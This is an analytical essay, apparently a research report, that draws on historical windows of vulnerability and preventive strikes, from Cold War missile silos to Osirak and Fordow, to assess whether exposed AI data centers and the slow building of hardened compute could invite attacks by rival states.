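The administration's next plan was to put 100 missiles in 100 new silos built close together, so that warheads exploding over one silo would disable those aimed at its neighbors. The plan relied on this effect, called fratricide, which skeptics had earlier cited as a reason to doubt that the old silos were in danger. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, found that nobody fully understood the effect. The plan also needed much stronger silos, which had not yet been shown to work. A version with extra shelters and missile defenses would not have begun operating until 1993.

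Scowcroft's commission concluded that the country had expected too much of one missile. It accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos with part of its force. But it judged land-based missiles, bombers and submarines together, and found that an attack on one would give warning to another. Missiles from Soviet submarines could reach American bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before missiles from Soviet territory could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the president would have time to launch the land-based missiles. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to take off.

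The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a small, single-warhead missile for the early 1990s. The small missile could be mobile, and an attacker would gain little by using one or more warheads to destroy a single warhead. The commission thus chose to leave the silos exposed for about a decade. *The Politics of Saving the MX*, published in *The New Leader* in 1983, dismissed the report as a shrewd political package for acquiring the MX. The criticism had some merit, because the MX carried ten warheads and the missile it replaced carried three, so the change would make a vulnerable silo a more tempting target.

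Even that plan was cut, from 200 missiles in protected sites to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos (Zwart, 2012). By 1989 President George H. W. Bush had pushed the small missile back to 1997 and the House of Representatives had voted to give it no money (Air Force Magazine, 1989), and it never entered service.

### What Soviet forces could actually do

Podvig checked the American estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. American intelligence had credited the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s with a CEP of 220 to 280 meters, but Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated it at 350 to 400 meters. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1988.

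The difference greatly changes the estimate of how many silos a Soviet attack could destroy. American intelligence reported in 1981 that an attack could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos, and that the figure would reach about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig estimates that the Soviet force barely reached the 75 to 80 percent level in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He concludes that the window did not exist, though his estimate also fits the slightly weaker claim that the danger to the silos arrived about ten years later than Americans feared.

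Podvig's simple model ignores fratricide and assumes that 85 percent of Soviet missiles work. With the American figures for accuracy and explosive power, it reproduces the American projections, so the disagreement comes from the data rather than the method. The Soviet tests covered about 6,300 kilometers, while an attack on the United States would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig lacked the details needed to correct for the difference, but accuracy usually gets worse with distance.

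The documents also suggest that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to make its own missiles survive an attack. It strengthened silos, developed mobile missiles and built an early-warning system. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles far more accurate, a strange decision for a government preparing a first strike. *The Nitze Scenario* still argues that the largest Soviet missiles gave Moscow a first-strike capability it could exploit in a crisis, but gives no accuracy figures to counter the Soviet test results.

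According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet commanders saw in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected. They concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Americans saw the same exposure as inviting a Soviet attack.

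### What the absence of an attack proves

The silos stayed exposed throughout the 1980s and no attack came, even though American officials had announced the weakness and the dates by which they hoped to fix it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, in which a rival strikes because it sees a temporary weakness.

The case is much weaker evidence of how a government would behave if it believed it had a real chance to disarm its rival. If Podvig is right, Soviet planners knew their missiles were not accurate enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed at the time that the window was an "exclusively Western" idea that no Soviet authority had endorsed. Even if Soviet leaders had expected to destroy every silo, American submarines would have given them a strong reason to hold back. American debates about attacking the Soviet Union or China before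 they had large arsenals are a closer test, because the possible attacker did believe it had a window.

One decade without an attack is also weak evidence about how likely an attack was. If the chance had been 5 percent a year, which most people would consider terrifying, ten years would still have passed without an attack about 60 percent of the time.

Nitze had mainly predicted that the Soviet Union would take more risks, and he saw its invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as proof. *The Nitze Scenario* finds it more convincing that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, acted because he feared a pro-American government on his border and thought relations with the West had already broken down. Nobody can show whether he would have held back if American missiles had been more secure.

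### What carries over to AI compute

Nitze's opponents were right that one vulnerable part of a force does not make the whole force vulnerable. The vulnerability of American missile silos mattered less because submarines could do most of the same job. An AI project with enough survivable compute would be in a similar position, but a developer whose next model needs one very large cluster may have no comparable backup.

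For more than a decade, American leaders publicized a weakness to win support for fixing it, then rejected one solution after another, and the alarm lasted as long as the search did. The shelter plan shows that protection can be almost worthless until it is nearly complete. Dispersed compute could have the same problem if a project needs most of its chips to continue.

The comparison fails in one important respect because data centers, unlike missiles, cannot retaliate. The commission's argument about warning depended on the president being able to launch the missiles before they were hit. A data center cannot escape an attack this way, so its owner has to deter one by threatening to use other forces. That threat may be harder to believe, because an attacker could disable a data center with conventional weapons or sabotage and kill few people, whereas destroying the silos would have taken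 about 2,000 nuclear warheads and spread fallout over much of the United States.

In one way, this difference makes data centers less dangerous than missile silos. A president who believed warheads were heading for the silos would have had minutes to decide whether to launch the missiles or lose them, so a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Data centers hold nothing to launch, so a government that thinks they are about to be attacked can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

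## Have states attacked before a window closed?

Some states have attacked because they thought a window was closing. Others have let their best chance pass, and Germany did both within ten years. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states act on such chances in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). The theory that states attack before a window closes is hardest to reconcile with governments that did not attack when their odds were best, then either never attacked or attacked later with worse odds.

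Van Evera found more support for the theory when he tested it on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. If windows matter, he predicted, larger ones should produce stronger effects, such as more rushed diplomacy and greater distrust of agreements. Leaders should also cite the closing window as their reason for acting, and officials who think it large should want tougher policies than colleagues who think it small. Behavior in all three cases mostly fitted these predictions, although the United States did not go to war.

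Van Evera also uses the German case to compare windows with a strong rival explanation, Hitler's ideology. Hitler believed Germany should conquer land in the Soviet Union, and he saw Britain as a possible partner. Yet he attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940, after arguing that Germany's military lead might be gone in six months. Van Evera concludes that windows explain the wars in the west better than ideology does. He finds that both explain the invasion of the Soviet Union, and that only ideology explains the war against the Jews.

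These tests show how leaders behave once they see a window, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a window leads to war. Van Evera left out the most direct test, whether war is more common where windows are larger, because it would have required collecting a massive amount of data. He also chose Germany and Japan partly because their windows were so large.

### Germany in 1905 and 1914

In 1905 Germany had an unusually good opportunity to fight France. Russia, France's ally, had just lost a war against Japan and faced a revolution at home, so Germany had little to fear on its eastern border. Its quarrel with France over Morocco also gave it a pretext. The German government helped force the French foreign minister out of office and demanded an international conference. When the conference went mostly against Germany in 1906, the German government accepted the result rather than go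 to war.

German leaders had several reasons to hold back. Britain might have joined France, and Morocco was a small prize. On 31 December 1905, Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote to his chancellor that the government would have to suppress the socialists at home before it could fight abroad. German leaders also feared the future much less than they would in 1914, because Russia's recovery was still far off.

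By 1914 Russia had recovered and was expanding its army. General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued during the July crisis that Germany would never again be so well placed to fight, because neither France nor Russia had finished enlarging its forces. In early 1918 Bethmann Hollweg, defending the decisions he had made as chancellor, called the war "in a certain sense" a preventive one. The generals had told him that Germany could fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

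German officials also treated Austria's quarrel with Serbia as a test of Russia's intentions. They reasoned that if Russia was willing to fight over Serbia, it would have fought sooner or later anyway, and Germany was better off finding out while it was strong. This argument makes a very risky move seem to have almost no downside. It also leaves out the possibility that a government willing to fight in one crisis might never have started a war itself.

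A closing window was only part of the cause of war in 1914. The German army had a secret plan to seize the Belgian fortresses at Liège within days of mobilizing. German civilian leaders did not know about the plan, so they thought they could mobilize and still have time to bargain. Russia mobilized early because its leaders believed that the first side to mobilize would gain a large advantage. Van Evera uses 1914 as a leading example of the dangers of both first-move advantages and windows, so it is not clean evidence for either.

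Germany lost its empire and its monarchy in the war, and Van Evera judges in retrospect that the window was never real. Fear of the future seems to have influenced the two decisions more than the odds of winning did. German leaders risked war when they expected to be overtaken, even though they had passed up a more favorable one when they felt fairly safe.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders saw several windows closing at once. Their navy was stronger than the American fleet in the Pacific, but a large American shipbuilding program would reverse that between 1942 and 1944. The war in Europe had left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended. Then, in July 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had enough in stock for two years at most, after which its warships could not have sailed.

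The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, told a government conference in September that Japan then had a chance of winning but was growing weaker while its enemy grew stronger. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

The deadline made Japan's decision worse by rushing it. In early September the government gave itself until 10 October to choose between war and peace. That date slipped, but when officials met on 23 October, the army's chief of staff objected to spending four or five more days on study. A week later two cabinet members asked for one extra day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if the meeting had to last all night. The leaders seem never to have seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

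Haste hurt diplomacy too. In mid-October, Tojo's predecessor as prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, thought a compromise with the United States was possible. Tojo, then a member of Konoye's government, opposed exploring it because it would take too long. He also doubted that the United States would honor an agreement once it had grown stronger, an almost textbook case of the commitment problem.

Japan had other motives, since it had been fighting in China for four years and wanted an empire in Southeast Asia. But those motives do not easily explain an attack on the United States, which had ten times its industrial power. Van Evera finds it hard to imagine the decision without the closing windows. The war ended in Japan's complete defeat.

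Two features of the case matter for AI. The United States meant the oil embargo to restrain Japan, but it gave Japan its most urgent deadline. A state that cut off a rival's chip supply while building protected compute of its own could create similar pressure. The dangerous period was also short. Van Evera thinks that if war had been put off until spring 1942, it might never have come, because by then a German victory in Europe, on which Japan's plans depended, looked doubtful.

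### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

From 1945 until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. On paper this was one of the largest windows in history, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it closed. The advantage was smaller than it looked. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American leaders also had less time than they expected, because the first Soviet test came months, if not years, earlier than most predictions.

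A second window opened soon afterward. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union could reach American territory only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbors. American defense spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $44.0 billion in 1952. Officials expected the resulting lead to be large but temporary, because the Soviet arsenal would grow.

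Van Evera's American test relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of this period, *A "Wasting Asset"*. In 1950 and 1951, when American officials thought the United States was weak but gaining strength, they advised caution. If the Soviet Union had closed the roads to West Berlin, the United States would not have sent troops to reopen them. By 1952, American plans included sending troops up the closed roads, and fighting a general war if the Soviet Union attacked the city. Soviet policy became more cautious as American strength grew.

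In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a message to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the "most propitious moment". Van Evera gives several reasons why he did not pursue the idea. The United States was going to lose its superiority but not fall behind the Soviet Union, so its leaders had little fear for the country's independence. War would have been very costly, and allies would have objected. Soviet policy had also softened after Stalin's death in March 1953, which made a later war seem less certain.

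Scholars disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war during the Cold War. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Trachtenberg held that the impulse toward it was much stronger than many scholars had realized, but two of the reviewers thought he pushed the point too far. His later account in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) stresses restraint. It explains that NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, called for building enough strength to force the Soviet Union to retreat, but that no government carried this out. The military balance took two years to shift, and by then President Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954, American strategy was essentially defensive.

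Moral objections may also have mattered. A 2017 essay republished by Bunk, a website on American history, argues that the leading figures in Cold War foreign policy thought preventive war fundamentally un-American. Eisenhower's message suggests that the objection was not absolute. It may have added to the effect of the high costs by making officials less willing to look for a plan that might succeed.

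Not all of the reasons for American restraint in 1954 would apply to a rival's training run. American leaders could tolerate equality with the Soviet Union, but a government that believed the run would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would expect permanent inferiority, which is closer to what Japan's leaders feared in 1941.

### The United States and China, 1963–1964

China's first nuclear test was another deadline for the United States. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct how two presidents responded. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and that the United States should prepare to act unless China gave up its program.

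On 10 June 1963 Kennedy declared that the United States "will never start a war" (quoted in Bacevich, *Tailors to the Emperor*). Five weeks later he asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

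American officials kept looking for a way to act alone or with Taiwan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had already warned in April 1963 that open force was unrealistic without Soviet approval, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. When Taiwan's representative suggested a commando raid in September, Kennedy doubted that the aircraft would reach their targets. In December the Joint Chiefs produced a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

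The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. China's leaders would have every reason to remain cautious, because American forces could strike China without China being able to strike the United States. A second study, in April 1964, examined the case for attacking. A successful attack would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build nuclear weapons, but it would delay China's program by only perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and might have facilities that American intelligence had missed.

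US intelligence on China's first bomb was badly wrong. CIA analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they identified a site at Baotou as the reactor that would produce it. China was using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule but which had been producing suitable material since January 1964. In August the CIA estimated that the test would not come until after the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before China tested the bomb, the CIA revised its estimate and said that a test could come at any time, probably within six to eight months.

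By then President Lyndon Johnson had decided to let the test happen. On 15 September his senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and he agreed. They left open striking if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in a joint effort.

Lyndon Johnson had several reasons not to attack. He was running for election as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Burr and Richelson cannot say which reason mattered most, or whether the president ever read Robert Johnson's studies. They also leave open whether Kennedy would have attacked had he lived.

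Robert Johnson's forecast proved largely accurate. China did not become more aggressive toward its neighbors after the test, and within a decade the United States was building better relations with it. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program is the most useful Cold War case for thinking about AI. The American government had a fairly clear deadline, the president found the prospect of a Chinese bomb intolerable, and for a time China could not strike back with nuclear weapons. The government held back largely because an attack would have delayed the program by only a few years and had serious political and military consequences. Its experts also misidentified the crucial facility and misjudged the date of the test, even though satellites could photograph the test tower, a kind of sign that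 the end of an AI training run would not leave.

### Osirak and the attack before a deadline

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the closest match to a strike shortly before a training run ends. Iraq had not yet loaded fuel into the French-supplied reactor. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that the reactor would start operating in July or September. Bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Begin said no Israeli government would then be able to order an attack.

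Israeli aircraft could have hit the building as easily in October as in June, but the later attack would have harmed more civilians and so done Israel more political damage. The end of a training run, by contrast, would make an attack less useful, because the owner could already have copied the weights.

Israel's election, due on 30 June, gave Begin another deadline because he feared that a new government would not attack. Iraq was also at war with Iran, which limited its ability to respond. These circumstances make it hard to know how much the fueling date mattered by itself. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but Israel suffered no military retaliation at the time.

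The attack destroyed the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions was less favorable to Israel. Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons program when Israel attacked. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult. The program was inefficient, but by the Gulf War of 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

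Defenders of Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor can argue that Iraq never built a nuclear weapon. Iraq spent ten years on a harder route to one, until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the program. This defense depends on a war that Israel could not have foreseen when it attacked. Without that war, the attack would have replaced a visible reactor under inspection with a hidden program that had stronger political support.

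### Fordow and the "zone of immunity"

Iran's move of uranium enrichment to Fordow resembles the other AI window, in which a state moves exposed assets into protected sites. Iran built the Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009, before it had begun operating. Over the next few years, Israeli leaders argued about whether to attack Iran before it moved too much of its enrichment there.

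Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, warned of a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran's nuclear program would be so well protected that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it, whether or not Iran had decided to build a bomb. By his argument, Israel would have to attack before the protection was finished, which could be well before Iran finished a weapon.

American officials accepted that Israel's window was closing but did not share its urgency. The United States had heavier bombs, designed for deeply buried targets, so its own window would stay open longer. The Obama administration urged Israel to wait to give sanctions and negotiations time to work. Some Israeli military and intelligence chiefs also opposed an attack. Israel did not attack, and Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow around the start of 2012.

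A 2015 agreement then reduced the danger for a time, because Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and accepted closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the following year. By 2025 it was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, more than 13 years after Barak's warning. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel had a new window because it had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024, and Iran could be expected to repair some of those losses. Israeli leaders also said Iran was getting closer to a weapon, although American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building one. The window that Barak described does not explain the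 timing of the attack, since Fordow had been in use for years.

Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was probably one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called the damage severe but thought Iran could begin enriching some uranium again within months. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. IAEA inspectors then lost access to the uranium and could not verify where it was. Uranium in containers is easier to move than an enrichment plant, much as a copy of a model's weights is easier to move than a data center.

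On 28 February 2026, only eight months after the attacks of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and gave its nuclear program as one of their reasons. During this second war, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

Fordow gives mixed evidence about hardening. Israel said openly that its window to attack was closing but let it close, so a visible move to protected sites did not force an attack. But the site was still vulnerable to the United States. A state that buried its AI compute would have to consider which rivals could still reach it, and for how long.

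### Which nuclear programs states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across many countries. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, including the American debate over attacking China's.

"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or to consider it, when they felt especially threatened by the country developing it. This was more common when the two states had fought before, when the country developing the program was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Israel's attack on Iraq fits all three conditions.

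The finding is a reason to focus on the relationship between the two states rather than the timetable. Many countries have built nuclear facilities that were exposed for years before becoming harder to attack, but few had a neighbor that considered bombing them. For AI, this suggests that the same construction program would be much more dangerous between hostile states than between friendly ones. The finding does not show how much a closing window adds to the danger when hostility is already high, which is the situation that matters most for the United States and China.

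### The windows that nobody recorded

Every count of windows has a selection problem, because windows that pass without a war tend to leave fewer records. After a war, historians can usually learn from archives, memoirs and debates about its causes whether leaders feared a closing window. A government that sees an opportunity, discusses it once and moves on may leave only one classified memo, and a government that never considers attacking leaves no record.

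Known cases overstate how often governments attack before a window closes, because wars are more likely to be recorded than windows that pass in peace. Suppose that 200 windows opened over a century and governments attacked in 10 of them, a rate of 5 percent. If historians knew about all 10 wars but only 10 of the 190 peaceful windows, the known cases would suggest that governments attack half the time. Van Evera quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his claim doesn't show how many windows passed in peace during those 70 years.

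The Chinese case shows how long a window that closed without an attack can stay hidden. The historian Gordon Chang first documented Kennedy's interest in attacking China in 1988, a quarter of a century after the events. Bundy, who had taken part in the discussions, dismissed them in a book published that same year as talk with no serious planning behind it. Burr and Richelson later found evidence of contingency plans and repeated approaches to Moscow. When they published their article, Robert Johnson's main study of an attack was still mostly classified. Governments less open than the American one may have considered attacks that outsiders will never learn about.

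The records of actual wars are also biased, because leaders who want a war for other reasons have a motive to say that time is running out. Hitler argued that windows were closing to persuade skeptical generals in 1939, and Bethmann Hollweg's remark of 1918 made Germany's decision to go to war look more defensive. Van Evera's third prediction, that leaders will explain their actions by pointing to windows, is therefore easier to satisfy than it seems. The evidence from Japan is stronger because much of it comes from private meetings before the decision, where officials were arguing with one another.

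Some windows that passed without an attack may also have been more dangerous than they look. A government may have held back because its rival offered concessions, because an ally restrained it, or because its plan happened to look unworkable that year. The American record on China contains hints of the last two.

### Whether the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons

Most of the targets in this section's cases had no nuclear weapons, which is an important difference from the United States and China, since both have them.

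| Possible attacker and target | What was closing | Attack? | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France, 1905 | Russia's temporary weakness | No | No |
| Germany against Russia and France, 1914 | The time before Russia's army expanded | Yes | No |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Japan's naval lead and oil supply | Yes | No |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The American atomic monopoly | No | No |
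| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | A large American nuclear lead | No | Yes, a small but growing number |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | The time before China's first test | No | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | The time before the reactor had fuel | Yes | No |
| Israel and Iran, about 2012 | The time before enrichment moved underground | No | No |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Iran's temporary military weakness | Yes | No |

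None of the four attacks in the table was against a country with nuclear weapons. In August 1969, while its troops were fighting China's along their border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear forces. China had by then been testing nuclear weapons for almost five years. No attack followed, and Burr and Richelson say it remains unclear whether the threat was serious.

There is at least one exception outside these cases. In February 1991 Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, the missiles did no serious damage to the site, and Israel did not retaliate. The episode shows that nuclear weapons do not make such an attack impossible, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop a nearly finished project.

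## The years spent building protected compute

In late 2026 the largest AI data centers are exposed to attack, and protected replacements would take years to build. But there is little public sign that anyone has started protecting compute on the scale frontier training needs.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's survey of large AI data centers covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Together they could supply 15.7 gigawatts to their chips, more than New York City's peak electricity demand. The five largest sites, all in the United States, had 28 percent of that capacity. The largest had as much computing power as about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

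AI compute as a whole is less concentrated than these figures suggest. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then in the survey held about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest was presumably in smaller sites. An attacker who destroyed a few of the largest data centers could interrupt a training run, but the country would keep most of its chips.

Compute is much more concentrated by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of advanced AI compute at about three-quarters in 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes compute that Chinese companies rent remotely, which may be outside China.

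Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This makes little difference to an attacker but matters a good deal for recovery, because a government that wanted to gather its surviving chips into one project would need the cooperation of only a few companies.

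### What the attacks in the Gulf showed

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from an intercepted drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

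Recovery has been slow. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in mid-September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon gave no date for finishing repairs. The attacks continued, so six months is not a clean measure of how long repairs take. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

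The damage also exposed a weakness in how cloud companies plan for failure. They divide each region into zones with separate buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this arrangement has limits if an attack damages several facilities in the same region. Separate zones protect well against accidents because these rarely happen in several places at once, but an attacker can hit several zones together.

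These attacks are good evidence that data centers are exposed, but they tell us almost nothing about whether windows of vulnerability lead to attacks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon because it supported the American military. The war had already begun, the sites ran ordinary cloud services, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to stop an AI project before it became safe from attack. The sites were also within easy reach of Iran's drones, whereas most of the largest AI data centers are in the American interior, far from any rival's territory.

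Air defense helped but did not stop every missile and drone. The research institute MEPEI reports that Gulf states gave data centers the same protection as energy sites, and that their defenses intercepted roughly three times as many missiles and drones as were aimed at Israel over the same period. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, suggested that companies determined to build in the region might need missile defenses at their data centers (Fortune, 2026).

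Investors disagreed about whether to stay. *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) reports that Pure Data Centre Group, a London company, paused all new investment in Middle East projects after a missile or drone damaged one of its facilities. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund a week after the first attacks. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* describes Amazon and Microsoft going ahead with projects in Saudi Arabia, though Amazon's was for at most 50 megawatts by 2028, which is small for AI.

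The price of exposure is easier to measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf came to cost $5 million, 19 times the earlier price. They also modeled two versions of the war's effect on a data center in the UAE, which had been the most profitable of the ten countries they studied:

| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
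| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The insurance assumptions look generous to the UAE, since a company that insured its whole investment at the quoted price would pay about 5 percent. Even so, a short war would put the UAE slightly behind the United States, and a prolonged one would drop it to sixth place.

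The largest planned response is the UAE's. In September 2026 the government was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI project because of the war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six people familiar with the matter. The original plan was a single campus of about ten square miles. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites, and *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the government is considering putting infrastructure below ground. The project's main customer is uncertain, because OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had still not signed a lease more than a year after announcing its part in the project.

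Washington has so far mostly studied the problem. This year's defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI, whose tasks include assessing risks to infrastructure, according to Defense.info. Setting up a committee doesn't end the period of vulnerability or give a rival reason to act sooner.

### How long protection would take

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an ordinary large data center in the United States typically takes about 24 months to go from approval to running its first chips. They estimate 22 months for the UAE, leaving out the effects of the war, about 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Individual projects vary a lot, and one American site ran its first phase after 13 months. Reaching a full gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction at the sites Epoch AI examined in late 2025.

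Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, which implies six to ten years in the United States. This range is very rough because nobody has built an underground data center on the scale of today's largest campuses. Owners replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so the builders would have to design the halls around equipment that did not yet exist.

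Meanwhile, the exposed sites would keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and in mid-2026 it projected that the largest at the start of 2028 would have 3.7 million. By then, an underground site designed to match today's largest would still be years from opening, and its planned computing power would be less than half that of the largest site above ground. Even if a state finished its bunker on schedule, most of its compute could remain exposed.

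The case for a window of vulnerability is weaker for AI compute than it was for Cold War missiles. The United States had a fixed number of missiles to protect, but AI compute grows while its protection is being built. Exposure falls only if protected compute grows faster than the compute a frontier project needs.

### What exists in late 2026

Some companies have recently begun building data centers in underground bunkers designed to withstand nuclear attack, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. The owner of an American bunker business put the cost at more than $2,000 per square foot. Companies have also run ordinary data centers in former mines for years. But no developer has publicly reported a frontier training run at a hardened site.

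Spreading compute over several sites is further along than hardening it, though the usual reason is to get enough electricity rather than to defend against attack. In December 2025 China opened a network that links computing centers in 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and the figure does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model on the network.

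Computing in orbit is at a much earlier stage. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and Google said that month that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. These experiments are too small to protect a frontier project.

The "years of construction" are mostly still hypothetical. But the window they would create depends on a rival expecting compute to be protected, and a rival can expect that well before construction begins. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that the current building boom makes this an especially important time to address data center security. A rival reading such advice might reasonably expect some government to follow it.

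### How exposure falls over time

A bunker protects no compute until its builders finish it and install the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the chips, the most expensive part of a data center, typically arrive at the end of construction. For years, then, the owner would be spending heavily on the bunker while its existing compute stayed as exposed as before. The chance that an attack would cripple the project would stay level during construction, then drop within months as the chips were installed.

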